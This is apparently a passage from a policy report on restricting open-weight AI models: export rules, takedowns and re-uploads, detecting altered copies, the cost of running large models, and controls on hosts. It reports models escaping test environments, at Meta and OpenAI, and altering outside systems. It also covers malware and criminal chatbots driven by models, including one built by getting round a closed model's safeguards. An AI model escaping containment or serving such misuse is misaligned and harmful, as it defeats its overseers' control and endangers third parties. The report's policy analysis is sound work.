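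Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to the popularity of Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, their share of traffic among the top models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the directive. It shows that customers had alternatives, but not that the directive made them switch.

### The review that leaves out open weights

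An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which American officials can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the scheme apparently excludes open-weight models, though the administration has published little about it.

If so, the scheme's priorities are backwards. For an open-weight model, unlike a hosted one, the weeks before publication are the only time a review can change what people receive. MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that decision should exempt the newer model from the same tests.

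The usual objection is that users can strip out any safeguard that reviewers approve. Reviewers therefore shouldn't rely on refusals, but they could test a model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. MacCarthy wants the government to ban it, including from hosting sites and cloud services, but concedes that this would need cooperation from other countries, especially China.

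### China's draft

China has more direct power over open-weight models than the United States does, because its companies make most of the best ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop these companies from publishing weights at any time, and infers that officials did not consider models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to favor open releases, since free models bring Chinese companies attention and customers abroad and undercut the prices of their American rivals.

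On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Washington's June directive did nearly the reverse, targeting use but not deployment. China's draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

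The word "simplified" still implies a licence. If the final version keeps it, Chinese officials may get a formal chance to block the release of a model's weights, which no American rule provides. So far they don't seem eager to block releases. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro nineteen days after the draft appeared.

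| Measure | What it covers | Treatment of published weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (ECCN 4E091) | Transfers of closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Exempt | Unenforced from May 2025, removed in November 2026 |
| US directive of 12 June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not affected | Lifted; both models back on 1 July |
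| US voluntary review | Leading models before release | Apparently excluded | Operating, with few public details |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Exports of 23 AI technologies | Exempt if already public | Draft, with advance registration |

### Are weights speech?

Any American rule against publishing weights would probably be challenged in court, and nobody knows how the courts would decide. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

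Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code because people read and write it to exchange ideas. Most of the public can't read it, but the court in Junger's case compared it to a musical score, which means something to musicians. Researchers likewise publish weights so that other researchers can study and build on them. But nobody wrote or reads the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were set automatically in training. They resemble a compiled program more than its source code, and neither decision settled whether compiled programs are protected.

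Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict some of them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on one model with a proven ability to help make weapons might survive on the same reasoning. Requiring official permission for every release would be harder to defend, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that block speech before it is published.

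Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The Bernstein panel's complaints suggest that these protections might be clear standards, a deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. The text of the June directive included none of them, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it a "standardless export letter". But the directive dealt with a hosted service, so a court ruling against it might have little bearing on publishing weights.

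### Before publication and after it

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning resources that many users depend on and few parties supply. The R Street Institute is stricter, arguing that export controls work only where the chokepoint is physical, because inspectors can track goods by serial number but can't track software that way. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, also writes that controls have historically worked much worse on digital goods than on physical ones.

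R Street's version seems too strong. The June directive was legally shaky and perhaps unwise, but it cut off access without anyone inspecting a physical object, because every user depended on one company. A government has the same kind of leverage over unpublished weights, because only the developer has the file and a licensing office knows which company to contact. After publication, the remaining chokepoints are the chips and the hosting and cloud services that people use to get and run the file, and controls on those apply to companies other than the developer.

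A control before publication also has to cover the right developer. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, anyone who wanted a model that good could have downloaded a better one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot. Fable 5.2, however, has no open equivalent. An American rule against publishing weights would therefore matter most for models that American companies already keep closed, at least until one of those companies decides to publish or an open model catches up.

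*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that before controlling an emerging technology, US officials must by law weigh its development in other countries, the control's effect on American development, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread. A control on weights that Chinese companies already match would do badly on the first and third factors. Just Security's article on open-source models proposes judging each model separately before release and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones. That would fit the legal test better than a fixed computing threshold because reviewers could consider what was already available, though it would still bind only developers the government can regulate.

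Export law may still have some use after weights are published, against derivatives that their makers keep private. Suppose a company fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own collection of exploits and sells the result to a foreign police force as a system for breaking into phones. The published exclusion wouldn't cover the company's version, because only the original weights are public. If the company had specially designed its system to generate or deliver intrusion software, the Wassenaar entry could apply, as it does to a spyware console. A general-purpose model would not meet that test, however good it was at writing exploits.

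## Removing model files from hosting sites

US export law exempts published weights, but a hosting company can delete them without government action. Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, so deletion looks like an easy way to reduce the number of copies.

### How weights travel

Developers usually upload new models to Hugging Face. Many also use ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart, and makers of image models often prefer specialised sites such as Civitai. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists other routes, including developers' own websites, links on social media and USB sticks.

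Other people then copy the file. Some keep it on a private disk, and companies that run models for customers keep it on their servers. Others compress the model so that it fits on a home computer and upload the smaller version. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined language models that people had modified to remove their refusals, and found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each one. Three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 copies. Mostly different people modify and compress the models, and they don't seem to coordinate, so when someone deletes their modified model, the compressed copies stay online.

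Some of those copies are hosted outside Hugging Face. Ollama, a free program for running models at home, has its own library, from which a user can install a model with one command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used models without refusals. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Torrents don't need a hosting site. A torrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads it can also send pieces to others. The software checks each piece against a fingerprint that comes with the torrent, so nobody can corrupt the file by sending false pieces. The file stays available as long as the people sharing it have all the pieces between them.

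### Copyright notices and the LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. This kind of release, called a gated download, lets a developer choose who gets the file from its own site, but not what they do with it afterwards. A week later somebody posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users then put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta sent takedown requests. By then it was already available through several torrents, according to CyberScoop.

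American copyright law protects websites from liability for their users' copying if they remove the material when the owner complains. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a project called llama-dl and said that most copies of the project also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network. But llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it did not affect the torrents. In July Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download, which makes it hard to tell how much the notices would have mattered in the long run.

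Copyright may not cover model weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, generally can't be copyrighted, and it is unclear whether weights, which are numbers set by training, can be. A user can also object to a notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. A developer that released its model under a permissive licence has an even weaker case, because it has already given everyone permission to share copies.

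In 2026, Meta sent another legal notice, to the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing refusals from models. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project deleted its modified versions of Meta's Llama models from every repository it controlled. The project could not delete copies that other people had uploaded, and anyone with the original Llama weights could modify them again.

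### Developers who withdrew their own models

In April 2024 a Microsoft team released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, saying it had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights put them back online, which the licence allowed.

That August the company Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, and other users posted replacements. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, by ZXC172, labels one an archival re-upload, and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, notes that another has no connection with Runway.

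The replacements were very popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Among models whose pages dated from August 2024 to August 2025, two pages for Stable Diffusion 1.5, evidently re-uploads, received 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads. Their combined 3.5% exceeded the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded new model of the year. Some of these downloads were probably made by software fetching the model automatically, a problem that Longpre and colleagues found throughout the data. Even so, people clearly kept using the model after Runway withdrew it.

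Neither company had announced that its model was dangerous, so hosting sites had little reason to look for copies. The sites might cooperate more if a developer withdrew a model because it could help people make weapons.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai hosted thousands of small add-on files that adapt an image model to produce pictures of a particular person. Many users used them to make sexual images of women who had not consented. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 such models among the 221,304 files it surveyed on the site.

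In May 2025 Civitai banned these models, citing new laws and pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would seriously hamper the making of such images, at least temporarily. A rival site, Tensor.Art, also restricted models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

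Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but it had announced the ban beforehand, and users had organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the minimum number deleted, though the count excludes private copies and any re-uploads the reporter did not find.

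The re-uploaded models had names such as "Test model", so users could not find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. They had to know about a separate archive site that linked to the copies. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent, but had no explicit rule against models of real people. It did not answer 404 Media's questions.

More than a year later, Wang, Xu and Lin published *Monet* (2026), a survey of eight sites that host or index image models. It found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, a broad category that includes much ordinary pornography and many copyrighted characters. Sites had copied about 41% of these models from one another. An archive listed 8,318 of them, including 997 that were no longer on Civitai. Of the models the archive added in April 2025, 79% arrived on the 24th, the day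 after Civitai tightened its content rules and a few weeks before it banned models of real people.

The archive relies heavily on Hugging Face to store its files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files there to 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could remove them by acting against those accounts. But Hugging Face relies on users to report problems. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had no description or an empty one, and visitors who can't tell what a file does are unlikely to report it.

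### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model exist, and each has a 99% chance of being deleted, independently of the rest. The expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each copy's chance of surviving would have to be only about 1 in 1,400.

| Copies | Chance of deleting each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
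|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Independence means that deleting one copy doesn't change the chance that another survives, but real copies are not independent. If all 1,000 were on one site that had a 99% chance of agreeing to delete them all, the expected number of survivors would still be 10, but the chance that none survived would be 99%. For example, one of the three accounts behind most of the compressed language models had made 936 copies, 11% of the total. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected its data, though it is unclear whether the site or the owner removed them.

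If 990 copies of a model are on cooperative sites and 10 are on private disks that nobody can locate, the chance of eliminating the model is practically zero, however efficiently the sites remove theirs. Any remaining copy can also be used to replace all the others. Eliminating every copy is therefore a poor aim for any popular model.

### Recognising an altered copy

To stop people from re-uploading a deleted model, a site has to recognise it. The simplest way is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Wang and colleagues propose that sites share the hashes of models they have removed, so that each site can block files the others have deleted.

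Matching uploads against a list of known hashes would probably have caught many of the re-uploads from Civitai, because the people saving the models wanted exact copies. The archive site lets users look up a deleted model by its hash. But hash matching misses altered files. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes another replacement for Runway's page, which offers both an identical copy of the original file and a compressed version. A list containing just Runway's hash would block only the identical copy.

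Antivirus companies have long had this problem. Malware authors use programs called packers to compress or encrypt their code differently for each attack, so a list of known hashes is soon out of date. Defenders responded by matching fragments of code and monitoring what programs do. With models, the hash often changes even when nobody is trying to evade detection. People made the thousands of compressed copies that 10a Labs counted because they wanted smaller files, and all of these copies have different hashes from the original models.

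The nearest equivalent to matching fragments of code is comparing the models' weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained separately. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use such similarities to reconstruct a family tree of models, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

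A site enforcing a removal would have less to do, because it would only need to compare new uploads with the models it had removed. With 5,000 uploads a day and 20 removed models, it would make 100,000 comparisons a day. If one comparison in a thousand produced a false match, the site would still have about 100 false alarms a day to investigate.

These methods also have trouble with models made by merging several others, and with distilled models, which may share no weights with the original. People who deliberately disguise a model's origin are even harder to catch. Before release, a developer could add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's weights or behaviour, but ordinary compression, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or similar safeguards in the technical reports for the prominent open-weight models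 they examined.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that people can defeat watermarks and methods for inferring a model's ancestry, but argue that these tools make anonymous misuse harder. The framework, which Z.ai helped write, treats distribution platforms as one of the main places to control access after release, and so gives much of the work to companies other than the developer.

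Written descriptions are even less reliable for recognising models, but a few developers have used them to hinder copying. Wang and colleagues found 12 image models whose descriptions contained a long list of politically sensitive Chinese phrases, which the developers hoped would trigger censorship if anyone copied the page to a strictly moderated site. This works only against people who copy the description along with the model.

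### Casual users and very large files

Deleting most copies can still reduce use, because many people won't look beyond the usual sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Anyone who wanted a deleted Civitai model had to learn about the archive first, and some people presumably gave up. The studies of Civitai counted files and downloads, not the images people made, so they can't show how many people gave up.

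Downloads are highly concentrated on a few models. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 different models made up about 0.3% of the 851,000 in their data but received almost half of all downloads. A site could therefore affect many users by removing a few files. These records cover only Hugging Face, so they don't measure how many people use torrents or other sites instead.

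Convenience seems to matter a lot. The number of new applications using models without refusals rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic made refusals much easier to remove, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama's library. Other things changed at the same time, so this is only a correlation. But if people mostly use what they can install with one command, removing a model from both Hugging Face and Ollama could cut casual use substantially, even if torrents remained available.

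But like the customers of seized booters, those users have alternatives. Someone who can't find a particular model can download a similar one from the same site, so removing one model reduces its use more than it reduces misuse in general. Civitai's ban partly avoided this problem by covering a whole category.

Removal should work better for very large files, at least in the first days. About 95% of the image models that Wang and colleagues found were small add-ons. At 100 megabits per second, a 200-megabyte add-on downloads in 16 seconds. The 5.6 terabytes of an uncompressed Kimi K3 would take more than five days, and a version compressed to 2.5 bits per weight would take about 19 hours. Few people will save a file that size in case it is removed, and hosting it for public download is expensive.

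If a developer withdrew such a model within hours, there might be only a few dozen complete copies. Many would belong to companies that are identifiable from the site's records and might agree to delete them. With 20 copies and a 99% chance of deleting each, the chance of eliminating the model would be 82%. At 90% each, it would fall to 12%, and a single refusal would reduce it to zero. People with fast connections and plenty of storage would also tend to finish downloading first, and they are more likely than most to have the hardware to run the model.

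## Controlling the hardware and services that run models

A saved copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro does nothing until someone loads it onto a machine with enough memory, and hardly anyone owns such a machine. Copying the file costs little and happens once, but running it takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity for as long as it is in use. Most people who want to use the largest open models therefore rent the hardware or pay a company that already has it. Those suppliers have offices, customer records and bank accounts, so controls on them can restrict who runs a model even when possession of the file can't be controlled.

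### The cost of running Kimi

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each it needs 5.6 terabytes. At 4 bits it needs 1.4 terabytes, which is still too much for a single consumer machine, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

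The lower figure is the realistic one, because Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which is the same size, to work with 4-bit weights and published it that way. The format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes. *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on Hugging Face, puts the actual download at about 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot left some parts at 16 bits. Downloading that much at 100 megabits per second takes about a day and a half, compared with more than five days for a full 16-bit copy.

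Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the published 4-bit file would fit on six of them and a 16-bit version on 20. Providers usually rent them in servers of eight, so in practice someone would need to rent 8 or 24. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $10.85 per B300 per hour on 28 November. At that price, the 4-bit model would cost about $87 an hour to run, or $62,000 for a month, and the 16-bit version about $260 an hour.

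| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Servers of eight needed for 1.56 TB | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 1 | $87 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 2 | $152 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 2 | $110 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3 | $71 |

The oldest chip is the cheapest, but its three servers must exchange data for every word they produce, which slows them down. Prices also change quickly. The H200's rose 14.7% in one week.

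A bill of $2,000 a day would stop a bored teenager, but not an intelligence agency or a ransomware gang that asks its victims for millions. Ordinary customers pay less than this because one server can answer many people at once. Companies that run open models for others charge by the amount of text, so a few hundred questions might cost a few dollars. The expense of the hardware therefore mainly pushes people towards these companies, which is why a rule on them would have some effect.

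### Ways around the memory barrier

A patient user can manage with slower memory. Kimi uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which means reading about 55 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. A large server with no accelerators might read 600 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory, so it could generate at most about 11 tokens a second. If the weights sit on a fast solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second, each token takes five or six seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes about an hour and a half. Someone who needs a single answer can wait that long, but the drive is far too slow for an automated attack that needs thousands of steps, or for a business with customers.

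Compression reduces the hardware a model needs. QuantTrio's 2.5-bit version of Kimi K3 would fit on eight H200s, which cost about $55 an hour. But rounding the weights can't by itself shrink Kimi enough to fit on a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 0.09 bits for each of Kimi's weights. At 4.25 bits per weight, a card like that can hold a model of at most 60 billion parameters, and fewer in practice, because running the model also takes memory.

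Getting a large model's abilities onto such a card requires a different, smaller model. One way to make it is distillation, which means training it on a large model's answers. The data behind Epoch AI's study of consumer hardware include an example. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek then trained it on answers from R1, a much larger DeepSeek model, and the new version scored 62% in January 2025. By May a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61%.

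Closed developers try to prevent distillation by looking for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but they don't always catch it in time. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Someone who distils a downloaded model doesn't need an account, so the developer can't count the questions.

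Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This seems to be the newest measurement, but its data stop in August 2025. One of the last models it covers, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 from late July 2025, scored 53 on an index where OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, less than eight months earlier.

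The range is probably too short for difficult work. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap for open models of all sizes roughly doubled when the questions were secret, and small models might do even worse. Raschka examined flagship open models, most of them far too big for a gaming card, and several were already about two to six months behind at release.

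A forecast from this year implies a much longer lag. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models, so the total lag would be about two years. Osman calls the prediction conservative, but it is one person's guess. The two figures can both be right, because Epoch AI mostly used tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, while GLM-5.2 is known for long programming jobs, which are harder for small models. For the skills that matter in a cyberattack, it seems more sensible to assume a lag of one to two years than six months.

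### Who could be required to act

Four kinds of company stand between a published model and its users, and they see very different things.

| Party | What it can observe | What a law could require | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider that rents out servers | The customer's identity, payments and amount of hardware | Identity checks, reports of large rentals, shutdown after a warning | Customers with false identities or their own machines |
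| Company that runs open models for customers | Every request and answer | Filters, account bans, withdrawal of a model | Anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Payment firm | Who receives money, and from how many people | Refusing sellers that advertise misuse | Sellers who take cryptocurrency |
| Business that uses a model | Its own software | Not using certain models | Anyone willing to break the law |

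Companies that run open models are in the best position to see misuse. When such a company offers Kimi, it regains nearly all the control over its own customers that Moonshot gave up by publishing the weights. Stout calls these companies the likely "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Making them liable for misuse they could have caught would give them a reason to look for it. It could also lead cautious firms to drop open models, since they earn little from any one customer and would face a large risk.

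A cloud provider that rents out a bare server can see little of what the customer does with it. It knows that the customer has rented eight B300 GPUs for a week and may know how much memory they use, but a hospital and a ransomware gang can use the same amount. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal dealt with training, but running a finished model takes far less hardware, so a reporting threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary businesses.

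Payment firms have a surprisingly good record from the botnet era. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods that botnets advertised by email and traced the payments. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software on offer. Spammers could replace a seized domain in minutes, but finding a new bank took much longer. Pressure from payment processors also helped push Civitai to ban models of real people. Payment pressure suits a website that openly sells a model for crime, but it would not stop a criminal who pays an ordinary cloud company like any other customer.

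### Hosts that ignore complaints, and stolen accounts

Criminals have long been able to rent servers from "bulletproof hosts", companies that ignore complaints. Defenders can sometimes persuade a host's internet providers to disconnect it. In November 2008, the providers serving McColo, a Californian hosting company, cut it off. Several large botnets had their control servers there, and the world's spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight. Spam returned to its old level within about four months.

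Hosts can also change their names. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host, in July 2025. That November it also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its infrastructure out of reach.

A bulletproof host would find it harder to serve large models than botnets. A botnet's control server can be any cheap computer, so losing one costs the host little. A server with eight B300s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and is available from only a few suppliers, so the host would lose much more if police seized it. Hosts could easily offer smaller models, but customers can run those at home.

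Stolen cloud accounts are a more serious gap, because the thief gets to use a reputable company's hardware while the victim pays. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig reported that intruders had used stolen credentials to reach closed models through victims' cloud accounts, and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. At November's prices, that much would rent 22 servers able to run Kimi. In December 2024 Microsoft sued another group for stealing its customers' access keys and reselling the use of its AI service.

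In practice, most stolen accounts could not get that much hardware. Cloud companies limit how many accelerators a customer can start, the best chips are scarce, and a bill of that size attracts attention. A thief might have access for days or only hours, but even that can be enough. Ament and colleagues needed about $1,000 of computing for each of their Firefox exploits, which would rent a server with eight B300s for half a day.

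Suppose a share *h* of all misuse runs through companies that would obey a new rule, and a fraction *d* of that misuse would move elsewhere. The rule would then reduce total misuse by *h*(1 − *d*). With *h* at 60%, misuse would fall by 18% if *d* were 70%, but by only 3% if *d* were 95%. Nobody has measured either number for AI models. The booter seizures suggest *d* could be high, since attacks recovered within about six weeks even though most of the seized sites' customers never came back. But starting a new booter is cheap, while supplying the largest models would require substantial capital. So *d* is probably lower for a model like Kimi than it was for booters, and close to 100% for any model that fits on a gaming card.

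### Attackers who used AI models

The recorded cases are few, and they depend on outside services to very different degrees.

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, reported that hackers had emailed malware called LameHug to Ukrainian government offices. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. LameHug got some of its commands by sending written requests to an open-weight Qwen model that Hugging Face was running as a service. It used those commands to collect documents and information about the infected computer.

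Each computer infected with LameHug depended on Hugging Face during the attack. Hugging Face could have cut LameHug off by blocking its access keys, but researchers later found more than 200 keys in the malware, so blocking one would have achieved little. The model had 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, so the hackers could have run it themselves and had LameHug contact their own machine. Perhaps they chose Hugging Face because it was less work, or because traffic to a well-known website looks innocent. A rule on hosts would have made the attack somewhat less convenient and harder to disguise.

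In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first ransomware driven by AI. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, running locally through Ollama. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study and that it had never attacked anyone. The prototype shows that ransomware can get its code from a model that no provider monitors. However, the model takes up many gigabytes, so it would be hard to copy onto a victim's computer unnoticed. An attacker would more likely keep it on a server that the ransomware contacts, and police can seize that server like any other command-and-control server.

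The developer of the TuxBot botnet program used a language model while writing it. Unit 42 obtained the source code, which borrows from Aisuru, and judged it about 70% functional. TuxBot could spread by guessing passwords from a list of 1,496 combinations (the original Mirai had 62), and it could launch flood attacks. But all three of its main exploit systems failed, each for a different reason, and two of its five backup channels for receiving orders did not work. Unit 42 traced most of the bugs to the use of AI. The model had generated faulty encryption code, and the developer shipped it without checking it, along with stray reasoning text from the model and a safety disclaimer.

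TuxBot's failures are not reassuring, because Unit 42 repaired several of the broken features with a few requests to a language model. A more careful developer could do the same, and newer samples from April 2026 may already include such repairs. It is unclear whether TuxBot's developer used an open or a closed model, but this hardly mattered once the botnet was running. The finished program never contacts a model, so cutting the developer off from one would only prevent future versions.

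Some criminals buy access to models from other criminals. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot for fraud and malware that he had built on a small open model called GPT-J, closed it in August 2023 after KrebsOnSecurity revealed who he was. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks found new sellers using the same name. One had built their product on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and another on Grok, a closed one. Exposing the first seller quickly ended his business, as it might a booter owner's, but it did not end the trade. The Grok version also shows that criminals will use a closed model if they can get round its safeguards.

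These cases probably make attackers look more dependent on services than they are. Malware that contacts Hugging Face leaves access keys and network traffic for analysts to find. Someone who writes phishing emails with a model on a private computer leaves nothing that points to the model, so researchers are unlikely ever to record the case.

### The argument in Washington

The dispute over restricting open models escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the 16th. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, using banned Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that publishing a model openly did not excuse taking American intellectual property, and raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations, as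 Stout recounts.

Neither would obviously affect people who use Kimi. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce had considered listing several Chinese laboratories the year before, which it says would effectively bar American companies from using their models without a licence. Stout reads the law differently, and probably correctly. As with NSO, a listing would restrict American exports to the laboratories, and downloading a free file exports nothing. A listing could still deter companies from paying a Chinese laboratory for hosted access or technical help, and their lawyers might advise against the free file too.

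By the end of the month, Nvidia, which led an industry letter on the subject, and Anthropic had opposed blanket bans and urged the government to focus on specific risks and misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

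Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests only partly overlap. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it would lose customers if those models were banned, and it has long objected to limits on selling those chips to China. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Kimi. Tests that applied equally to open and closed models could still disadvantage open ones, because a developer that fails a test can add a filter to a hosted service but not to a published file.

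Chip controls act mainly before release, by making the next model harder to train. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027, and could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Stout thinks the controls are an expensive way to gain time. He cites a study of a 2007 American export rule, which found that the rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term but also led the affected firms to do more research and produce more patents of their own. Chips already in data centres will still run any model that people have downloaded.

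Under Stout's legal argument, narrower rules on services and transactions would stand a better chance in court than a ban on downloading a free model. Courts relied on the exemption for "informational materials" in US sanctions law when they stopped parts of the government's 2020 action against TikTok, and a download ban could fail for the same reason. The government could instead bar its own agencies and contractors from using a model, or forbid companies to sell services based on it, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

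Companies would probably obey a ban on commercial use. Banks, software firms and the main model hosts have auditors and something to lose, so most would comply within weeks. The ban would not require anyone to remove the file, and anyone could still download it. But most of the businesses that obeyed would have been doing no harm. The ban would reduce misuse mainly by stopping malware from using hosted models, as LameHug did, and a rule requiring hosts to screen their customers could do that while letting everyone else keep using the model.

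Stout would limit controls to the services that developers run themselves, where distillation happens, and leave the weights alone. He also notes that OpenAI disclosed that same July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, which is a reason to doubt that closed laboratories have their own models under control. This is a fair reply to people who think only open models are dangerous. But his proposal does not help with a downloaded model on private hardware, which runs without the developer's service.

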